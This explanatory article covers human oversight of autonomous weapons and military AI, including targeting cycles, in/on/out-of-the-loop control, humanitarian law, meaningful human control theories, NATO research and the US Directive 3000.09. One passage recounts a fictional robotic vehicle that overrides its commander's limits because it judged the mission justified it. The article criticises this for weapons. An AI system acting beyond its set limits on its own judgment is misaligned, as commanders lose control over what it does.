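# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and military AI in defence concept development and large-scale exercises

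## Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and where the human operator stands

Human oversight of autonomous weapons means the arrangements through which people direct, supervise and answer for weapons and military software that do part of the work of finding and attacking targets. Armed forces usually test such systems before buying them or putting them into service. They do this through concept development and experimentation, in which someone proposes a new way of operating, units test it, and the service decides whether to adopt it. Some of the testing takes place in large multinational exercises. In a live exercise, forces use real equipment on a range, at sea or in the air. A headquarters exercise takes commanders and their staffs through a simulated conflict without moving any forces. In a computer simulation, software models the forces and their weapons, so experimenters can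 run the same battle many times under different conditions.

How much control a person has in any of these settings depends a good deal on the kind of system, but the terms for these systems are used inconsistently. According to a 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse the narrower terms.

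### Kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further action by a human operator. This is in substance the definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, uses nearly the same words, and the ICRC (2026) says many states share its view.

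The user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will hit. The ICRC explains that the weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, speed or some other signal, and the weapon attacks if its software matches that signal to a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence. Missile defences on warships can detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves, and air-defence systems generally run on simple rules.

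The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

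A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives the remotely operated armed drone as an example. Software may help to fly the aircraft, keep the camera on a vehicle and guide the missile, but a person has selected the vehicle as the target.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on what counts as a "specific" group of targets. The US Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against the tanks on a certain road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends it to look for any tank of a given model is using an autonomous one. In September 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons made the same distinction.

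The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, whereas the chair of the UN group explained that its working description depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intent. A weapon that can select its own targets, but whose owners intend to use it only against targets an operator has chosen, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the American definition and autonomous under the UN description.

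A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees; newer versions learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar returns, ship-tracking signals and social-media posts. Computer-vision models find and follow vehicles and buildings in the images, and language-processing models search the text for signs of where hostile forces are and what they intend. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger an alert and can question the system in plain English. The users still make any decision to attack.

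### One drone-defence engagement

Military staffs divide an attack into a targeting cycle: finding a possible target, identifying it, approving an attack and assessing the result. In NATO's version, as Sari describes it for the Lieber Institute, political guidance determines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Staffs then find and study possible targets, check the intelligence, and confirm that each is a lawful objective. Just before the strike, the people carrying it out must positively identify the object as the target the staff validated. For targets that appear at short notice, the same tests apply in a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

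Drone defence shortens the cycle to seconds. In a hypothetical example, a small drone is flying towards an air base at 150 kilometres an hour. If the base's radar detects it 3 kilometres out and the defenders want to stop it at least 500 metres away, they have 60 seconds.

At detection, the crew knows only that something is there, and it may be a bird. Software joins successive radar returns into a track with a position, speed and heading. It then classifies the track by comparing its movement, camera image and any radio signal with stored examples, and checks it against the known positions of friendly aircraft. In this example, these steps take 20 seconds. The software then recommends a response, which need not be a shot. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* describes American guidance that puts denying and disrupting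 a drone's mission first and makes physical destruction a last resort. Jamming the control signal is one way to disrupt a drone, but this one is flying a programmed route without a control signal, so the software proposes an interceptor missile.

The operator now has to approve or refuse the shot. This means judging whether the track could be a friendly drone or a stray light aircraft, and where the wreckage, or the interceptor if it misses, will come down. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the drone, which leaves at most 30 seconds for these judgements. If the operator approves, the system fires and the crew assesses the result. If the interceptor misses, the crew returns to the track with less time than before.

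If ten drones arrive together and one operator must approve each shot in turn, the 30 seconds shrink to three per drone. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) already raised the possibility that swarms would require faster decisions than one person can make. Colonel Marc Pelini, of the American military's joint counter-drone office, said then that they had no authority to take the human out of the loop.

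### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of detection, decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves the particular engagement. At the air base, the launcher cannot fire until the operator consents.

With a human on the loop, the system classifies the target and fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. The operator has 30 seconds to object instead of consent, and if the operator does nothing, the interceptor launches. Such a system is still an autonomous weapon because it needs no further input to attack. The US Department of Defense calls it "operator-supervised".

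When the human is out of the loop, nobody monitors individual engagements. People decide beforehand on the area, the duration, the target profile and how closely the software must match a target to that profile.

The consequences of losing a radio link, which enemies may jam deliberately, differ greatly between the arrangements. A system that needs human approval does not fire if the link fails, so it does not shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake, but it also does not stop a hostile drone from reaching the base. This holds only if the designers have not built in a fallback mode that lets the system continue alone. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive ruled out such a fallback for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which were not to select new targets themselves after losing communications. The 2023 text omitted that sentence but kept a broader rule that a weapon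 unable to stay within its commander's limits, such as those on time and area, must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Without a link, the weapon cannot obtain that input and must therefore end the engagement.

Even the 2012 rule allowed a weapon to finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, jamming then cuts the link to the drone, and onboard software steers it through the last stretch. Wood and colleagues call this use of AI "last mile targeting". The drone remains semi-autonomous while it keeps to the marked tank. If it loses that tank under trees and switches to another that nobody chose, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

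When a supervisor on the loop loses the link, they can no longer veto an attack, but the weapon can still fire. It then runs unsupervised unless its designers have made it halt when the signal drops. If it does halt, an enemy with a jammer could switch off the base's defences. A weapon that works with the human out of the loop is unaffected, because it never depended on the link. However, its user may have no way to call it back if a bus drives into the area, leaving the limits set before launch as the only control.

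### The legal duties and the people who carry them

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies under all these arrangements. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precautions requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

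These duties fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* extends the responsibility for judging lawfulness to those who execute one. At the air base, these people include the staff officers who plan the defence and mark out the zones where weapons may fire, and the base commander who approves the plan. An operator who consents to a shot also decides upon that attack, and must refuse if the track looks like a light aircraft. If the commander sets the system to fire by itself, the commander takes on more of the decision, but an operator who sees a plain mistake and has time to stop it must still do so.

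Autonomous weapons strain this scheme because verification consists of several tasks. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute says the attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether such an object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the thing about to be hit is that object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. People can complete all four tasks before launch when an operator selects the target, but when the weapon selects it, the machine has to do the confirmation, and can do so only after launch.

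Sari concludes that the law lets people delegate parts of verification to software, provided they can anticipate how the software will perform the task and account for it afterwards. The ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks but reserves legal judgment to humans. Sari reads this as requiring the user to be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. He objects that this rule, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

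The objection is stronger against the absolute wording than against the limits that the ICRC proposes on targets, area, duration and situations of use. A ship's captain who activates a missile defence for an hour over empty sea has few possible strikes to foresee, but the list of possible strikes over a town has no obvious end. Sari sees three possible designs for cases that nobody foresaw. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which takes time; weigh the civilian harm itself, which experts widely agree is beyond current systems; or break off the attack, which makes the weapon less useful to the side that launched it.

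### When a person gives the order

A decision-support system seems to avoid these difficulties because a person selects the target and can carry out all of the verification. The ICRC therefore does not class such software as an autonomous weapon when a human makes the decision, and the US Department of Defense excludes non-weapon systems from its directive.

But for the operator with three seconds for each drone, software has already found the track, classified it, ranked it and proposed the shot. The operator is formally in the loop and free to refuse, yet has no time to look at anything that might contradict the screen. The ICRC warns that a person in this position can become a "human rubber stamp". Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question, and stress makes this bias stronger. Users of a machine-learning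 system may also be unable to find out how it reached a result. Its training data go out of date as the enemy changes tactics, and where several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can pass through all the rest.

A person's approval can still matter a great deal. A staff officer with ten minutes and a second source of intelligence can reject a bad recommendation, and the ICRC expects that careful use of these tools may reduce civilian harm, for instance by alerting forces to civilians near a target. Wood and colleagues are right to warn that a criticism of one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another. A faulty Harpy endangers the area into which its crew launched it, whereas a faulty classification in a shared targeting system can reach every headquarters that uses it. The criticism that does apply to both is that the person may have lacked the understanding,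 time or power over the attack to be responsible for it. Diplomats and scholars debate this test under the term "meaningful human control".

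## What makes human control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 the term was a central theme of the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). The group holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of the relevant decisions about lethal operations, and so remain morally responsible for them.

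Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could both accept the principle of meaningful human control because it does not specify how much control is enough or who must have it. The United States objected that the term was subjective and ambiguous, and others preferred different words. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, list enough adjectives and nouns ("sufficient", "substantive", "supervision", "agency") in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* to make dozens of rival phrases. They also explain "nominal human control", a term from the UN talks for including a person in the system mainly to satisfy policy, much like the ICRC's "human rubber stamp".

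Van Diggelen (2019), a Dutch defence researcher, set out the extremes of the debate in the slides *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*. One view is that people must control each attack, not only the overall operation, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. The opposite view is that battle is too fast for human involvement and that software with built-in ethics could make war more humane. The main theories fall between these positions and differ on when people must exercise control and what they must control.

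### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), begins with three reasons why having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters morally. They may have too little information to do more than push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone who deliberately causes an outcome can lack meaningful control if they do not understand what the system can do.

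Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on a theory of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can make that process unresponsive to reasons. An agoraphobic, for example, may see an injured stranger in the street, recognise an excellent reason to help, and still be unable to go outside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its operators and its displays as a single decision process, and apply the same test to the whole.

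Their "tracking" condition requires this process to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They express it through conditionals about what would happen if things were different, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, if the relevant fact is whether children are present at a target, the system would register them if they were there and not if they were absent. If the commander's reasons for attacking changed, the system's behaviour would change too.

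A weapon's good record of results does not prove that it meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised rocket launchers by the camouflage nets over them would have the same defect, even if every object it had hit so far was a launcher.

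The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must realise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. An airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do. If the designers made that check impossible, responsibility can pass back to them.

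On this account, an autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, and putting a human in the loop does not guarantee such control. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of a legislator or designer instead of the operator, and people who accept the condition can still disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Since no sensor is perfect, somebody also has to decide how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose.

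### Control through planning and control through limits

In 2019 the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof drew on the way armed forces plan attacks to argue that control over force is spread across the whole targeting cycle, from the people who set objectives to those who carry out the strike. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, for example, may never see the target and depends on what colleagues established beforehand. If military practice already works this way, it makes little sense to look for control over autonomous weapons only in the last seconds before impact.

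In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) credit Ekelhof and Eklund with identifying four elements that existing definitions share. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a means of intervening and enough time to use it. Developers must test the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and an accountability framework must cover it from design to disposal. Much of this work takes place long before an attack. Other scholars, including O'Connell and Asaro, reject this broad view of control and insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

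The ICRC approaches control mainly through limits on use. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also wants supervision that allows a person to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

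### One munition, one hour

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander sends a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area and dives at its target like the Harpy, to search 50 square kilometres of farmland for an hour. Its software recognises rocket launchers in camera images and attacks them without first needing human approval. Staff officers checked the area that morning and found that the inhabitants had left. A crew watches the video and can stop a dive.

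After 20 minutes, jamming cuts the link and the munition continues without it. At 40 minutes, the munition finds and destroys a launcher in a farmyard. The explosion also kills a family who had returned to the farmhouse ten minutes earlier.

Under the ICRC's limits, the operation went wrong at minute 20, when supervision ended. The munition should have stopped searching then. The family's presence makes the result worse and shows that the area was unsuitable, but the loss of supervision would have been a fault even if the farm had been empty.

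Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires that the system be able to respond to the family's return. Software that recognises only launchers could not do this. The crew could while they had a picture and a working link, so the system as a whole might have satisfied tracking until the jamming. After that it did not. A munition that could also detect people near a launcher and break off its dive might have satisfied tracking without any link. Their tracing condition is separate. It is met if someone in the chain, such as the commander, understood that the munition would keep attacking after it lost contact and could not detect civilians, and it fails if nobody in the chain was in a position to know this.

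On Ekelhof's view, an investigator would examine the staff work. If the officers had good reason to expect the farms to stay empty all day, the deaths were a terrible error in an operation that people still controlled, as when a shell lands on people who have just walked into a field. If refugees had been returning to the district all week, the planners failed to exercise the control they had.

The verdicts differ more clearly if the same flight takes place over a desert that the staff have very good reason to believe is empty. Ekelhof's approach gives no reason to object. The flight probably satisfies tracking as well, because a family could not realistically have been at the target. The lost link still breaches the ICRC's requirement for supervision.

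Suppose the link holds over the desert, but the software selects targets by recognising camouflage nets, though it has so far hit only launchers. Somebody who checked the target type, time, location and link would find nothing wrong, although the ICRC would object if it learned how unpredictable the software was. Tracking fails even though every strike has hit a launcher, unless the crew can reliably correct the software. On the distributed view, the people who tested and approved the munition made the mistake.

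The ICRC's limits are the easiest for an outsider to verify, although they forbid some flights that endanger nobody. Tracking comes closest to what people want from a weapon, but it is hard to test because it concerns situations that have not occurred. Ekelhof's account fits military practice best. On its own, it shows where control lies but does not set a minimum amount.

### NATO's attempt to make control testable

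Scientists from NATO countries have tried to turn the idea into requirements that engineers can meet. Van Diggelen's slides show a first exploratory team with members from American, Dutch, British, German and Swedish research bodies. The team described human control along six dimensions, each a matter of degree. Applying these dimensions to the munition over the farmland shows how much control the crew loses when the link is lost.

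| Dimension of control | Before the jamming | After the jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among courses of action | The crew can allow a dive, stop it or end the search | No choices remain until the munition lands or strikes |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Live commands, plus the limits set before launch | Only the limits set before launch |
| Time to decide | The seconds between detection and impact | Whatever time the planners had before launch |
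| Understanding of the situation | Live video and the morning's check | The morning's check, which grows older |
| Understanding of the system | Training and a live status display | Training alone |
| Ability to predict behaviour | Predictions that the crew can correct as they watch | Predictions that nobody can correct |

A larger NATO research group then worked on the subject for four years. According to Boardman and McNeish, its working description was that humans have meaningful control when they can make informed choices in time to influence AI-based systems, so as to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. The group also drafted requirements for use in design and acceptance tests. Under one of these, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The square brackets, which are in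 the original, mark a placeholder that each project has to replace with a measurable figure and a test.

NATO released the group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group concluded that meaningful human control is a property of a whole system of people, organisations and technology, and that maintaining it takes work throughout an AI system's life. It identified 17 possible methods, including design practices, training for organisations and measures of operators' awareness. It found no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's announcement, and hoped its methods would lead to further research.

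The report distinguishes control in real time from control in advance, control by one person from control by many, and direct from indirect control. The group uses a "holistic bow-tie model" to show how the methods combine. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), several of whom belonged to the group, explain the model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. They adapted it from chemical industry safety diagrams, which place a dangerous event at the centre, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

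A person, a machine and the critical situation they face are at the knot of this bow tie. The layers around them grow larger, from the other systems they connect to, through the military organisation and society, to the global environment. For the munition, the left side would include the law, the choice of training images, the weapons review, the crew's instruction and the commander's order. The attack is in the middle, and the investigation, any trial and the changes to the software are on the right.

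Control can flow through this diagram in two ways. A crew that watches a dive and stops it exercises direct control, because what they see immediately affects what they do. Rules of engagement provide control in advance. Governments and commanders write them, trainers teach them or engineers build them into software, soldiers apply them in situations the writers never saw, and courts may judge the result. Flemisch and colleagues say that people should count as having meaningful human control only if they have enough ability, authority and freedom of action, and that they can then answer for the outcome.

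The model helps identify a missing piece, such as an operator who is accountable for a strike but has no authority to stop it. It does not show how much earlier control can compensate for the loss of live control. Flemisch and colleagues call the diagram a rough mind map and warn that control in advance weakens as time passes and systems grow more complex, until most people would no longer call it effective or meaningful. By that reasoning, the commander's order gives more control over the munition in the first few minutes than in the fortieth, and hardly any if the munition can wait for a week.

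### The case for looser standards

Many military researchers think that war will often make it impossible to meet a demand for live control. Besides jamming and the speed of incoming missiles, Boardman and McNeish point to bad weather that blocks communications, forces with more systems than people can supervise, and more information than anyone can absorb. In such conditions, control in advance may be the only kind available.

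Hepworth and colleagues make the argument from speed more forcefully. Armed forces want AI because it shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it. If each action has to wait for a person, the force loses that advantage, and an enemy who does not wait can act first. The delay may harm the people the system was supposed to protect. At the air base in the earlier example, some of the ten drones could get through if one operator had to approve every shot.

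At the same base, a requirement for live control could give an advantage to an attacker with a strong jammer. Advocates of autonomy also hope that software will make fewer mistakes than frightened, exhausted soldiers. If it did, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Van Diggelen's slides include this hope as one position in the debate, but it will remain only a hope until somebody compares the errors of soldiers and software under the same battlefield conditions.

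The United States prefers a standard that can accommodate these concerns. Its directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by learning how a weapon behaves, studying an area and deciding that the weapon is suitable for use there during the next hour. Judgment does not require the commander to be able to change the outcome afterwards.

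A good argument for the American word, "judgment", is that control in the plain sense can be worthless, since an operator who pushes a button by reflex controls the launch without exercising any judgment. But judgment is also of little use without the power to act on it. A crew member who sees the family on a frozen video image may correctly judge that the attack is wrong and be unable to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the view that "control" is preferable because "judgment" is more passive. The charge of vagueness does not help either side much, since "appropriate" needs as much interpretation as "meaningful". According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

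### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues proposed in 2026 to replace control with command. Their model is mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In 2023, Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a scheme of instructions given in advance, inspired by the directives that patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues go further and treat the machine as a subordinate that can use initiative within the commander's intent.

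They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the decision partway through and approves it.

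The story makes a fair case for delegation. The soldier needed surgery, nobody could spare troops to carry him, and he would have died if the vehicle had followed its orders and stopped at the tree. But the story is much less reassuring as a model for weapons. The vehicle exceeded its limits because it had lost contact and its software determined that the commander's larger purpose justified it. A munition programmed the same way might search beyond its assigned area because the commander clearly wanted the launchers destroyed. The American directive would require it to break off instead.

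The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete by the proposal's own account. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of mission command principles in which risk acceptance and competence apply to machines, mutual trust does not, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some circumstances. They suggest that testing, certification and joint training can give a commander confidence in a machine without full trust. This is reasonable for a vehicle on a familiar kind of route, but harder to justify where initiative means interpreting an order in an untested situation. A human lieutenant who goes beyond an order can also be asked to explain why and can stand trial.

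### Who answers, and whether a machine may kill

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons create one. They argue that because people design, approve and deploy every weapon, there is always a chain of human decisions and therefore of responsibility.

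People in the chain can contribute to a death without being culpable for it, so the existence of a chain does not settle the matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. In the farmyard case, the programmers knew nothing about the mission, the staff may have had sound reasons to think the farms empty, the crew had no link, and the commander relied on all of them. All of them contributed to the deaths, but possibly none deserves punishment. Convicting the crew anyway would be unfair and might be difficult. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

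Defenders of autonomy can answer that war has always produced accidents for which nobody was culpable, and that a state can compensate victims without proving anyone's guilt. This seems right for rare accidents. The answer is weaker if armed forces adopt weapons that make such accidents routine, because they could then divide the work so finely that nobody ever knows enough to be guilty. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, through its doctrine and rules. That could help correct bad practice, but it does not identify the person who should have known better.

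Tracing offers a way to close the responsibility gap without requiring a person to approve every shot. If an armed force must be able to name, before launch, someone who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects, any gap is a failure of design or organisation that the force can correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly reject the idea that delegating to a machine always abolishes human responsibility. The earlier human decision must, however, be informed.

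The objection from human dignity would apply even if accountability were perfect. Its supporters, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. In a common version of the argument, a decision to kill should be made by someone who understands what it means to take a life, and killing a person because software matched an image to a stored profile treats that person as an object.

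Sceptics reply that a shell does not understand this either, and that a pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud does not think of the victims as individuals. But in those cases a person chose the target, whereas here the munition's software did. How much this difference matters is open to doubt when the commander chose the area, the time and the kind of target. The original objection is strongest against a weapon that targets people by their appearance or movements. It applies less directly to one that targets launchers, although the soldiers inside die too, and the ICRC's proposals treat the two kinds of weapon differently.

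### Facts and values in the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate. They can measure how long operators need to tell a launcher from a lorry, how many munitions one person can supervise, how often links fail under jamming, and how quickly a survey of a farming district goes out of date. They can also compare the mistakes of software with those of soldiers given the same images and the same time. The argument from speed is also partly factual, and its strength varies with the weapon. It is persuasive for a missile defence system with seconds to react. A munition that has an hour to search can often wait half a minute for an answer, if the link works and the target stays where it is.

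Speed can also create dangers. Flemisch and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices that was too fast for people to manage. Opposing weapons that react to one another at machine speed might escalate a conflict in a similar way. Whether they would is also a factual question, but it is much harder to test because nobody can run the experiment with two real enemies.

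The dignity objection is about values, so evidence cannot settle it. Someone who holds it could accept that an autonomous weapon would kill half as many civilians and still consider its use wrong, while an opponent could think that refusing to use the weapon wrongs the civilians it would have spared. How much military advantage a state should give up to keep a person able to intervene, and whose reasons a weapon should track, are also questions of values.

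The responsibility gap involves both factual questions and questions of judgment. Investigators can establish what the commander knew about the munition, but whether punishment requires such knowledge is a moral and legal question. The bracketed words in NATO's draft requirements also raise both kinds of question. A test may show that operators with eight seconds to decide reject nine false targets out of ten, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and the answer may reasonably differ between an empty sea and a town.

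## What written policy requires before a system is tested or fielded

Governments have to turn contested phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" into rules a weapons programme can follow. The American rules, in Directive 3000.09, are among the most detailed any country has published. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed the present version in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news story, reports that the core of the directive stayed the same. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handles policy on new weapons, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

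The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 text dropped the word "human", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to the design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal, so it covers a prototype on a test range. It does not cover cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. An exercise in which an unarmed drone films vehicles and a program ranks them as targets could therefore fall entirely outside the directive, even if the same program later guides real attacks.

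For the weapons it covers, US Department of Defense policy partly specifies what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires in practice. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. The display must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system will each perform. A drone-defence launcher would fail this requirement if its screen did not show whether it was waiting for consent or firing by itself. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment.

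Testing must take place in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. Later changes, such as an update that lets a munition recognise a new kind of launcher, must also be tested to check that they have not weakened safety features.

The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for a decision. It leaves such thresholds to officials, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is sensible, since any weapon that fires might hit the wrong target, but it means that two programmes with very different error rates could both comply. Much depends on the independent test office that judges whether major programmes have met the standards, and the Pentagon's latest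 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer, must approve at both stages. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises the officials.

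Formal development begins when a major programme passes "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering the product that the department intends to buy. In smaller programmes it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, and the definition expressly distinguishes this from "testing, exercises, or experiments". The following table applies these definitions to a weapon that needs senior review.

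| Stage | Senior approval | Legal review | Evidence of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment or exercise before formal development | None | No fixed deadline tied to the experiment | The general design and testing rules apply |
| Decision to begin formal development | First approval | Preliminary review complete | A suitable design, with plans for testing it |
| Decision to field | Second approval | Full review complete | A demonstration that the controls, training and doctrine work |

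An army can therefore fly a prototype autonomous weapon in a large exercise, and let it fire at targets on the range, before any senior official has approved it under the directive. This order makes sense because officials cannot judge how people control a weapon until somebody has tried it. But a weapon's presence at an exercise does not show that it has passed a review. Prototypes sent to war still need approval, even if the programme is labelled an experiment, because the definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use.

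Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against equipment, in attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment;
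- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

Programmes that use an exemption must record their reasons before formal development and again before fielding. In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The weapon must still be tested and examined by lawyers, because other parts of the directive require this.

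### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart can be applied, for example, to a new radar-guided gun on a crewed warship. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them, while an operator watches and can stop it.

The first step in the chart is to check whether an earlier review already covers the weapon or the department intends only semi-autonomous use. Neither applies to this gun. The next step is to check whether it is an operator-supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship or staffed base from equipment used in a fast or massed attack. The gun fits that description, so it goes through the ordinary purchasing process without senior review.

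The gun would lose the exemption if its designers removed the operator's means of stopping it. A commander would also need specific approval to use its automatic mode against boats lying in a harbour, because the gun would no longer be defending the ship from an attack. Even if an exempt weapon targets only equipment, it can still kill a pilot, because a crewed aircraft counts as equipment.

The second weapon is a small armed drone that searches a trench line for an hour and attacks anyone it recognises as carrying a rifle. No earlier approval covers it, and it is meant to choose its own targets. Because it targets people, neither exemption for defence against equipment applies, and its explosive charge rules out the exemption for non-lethal force. Under the chart, it therefore needs a senior review.

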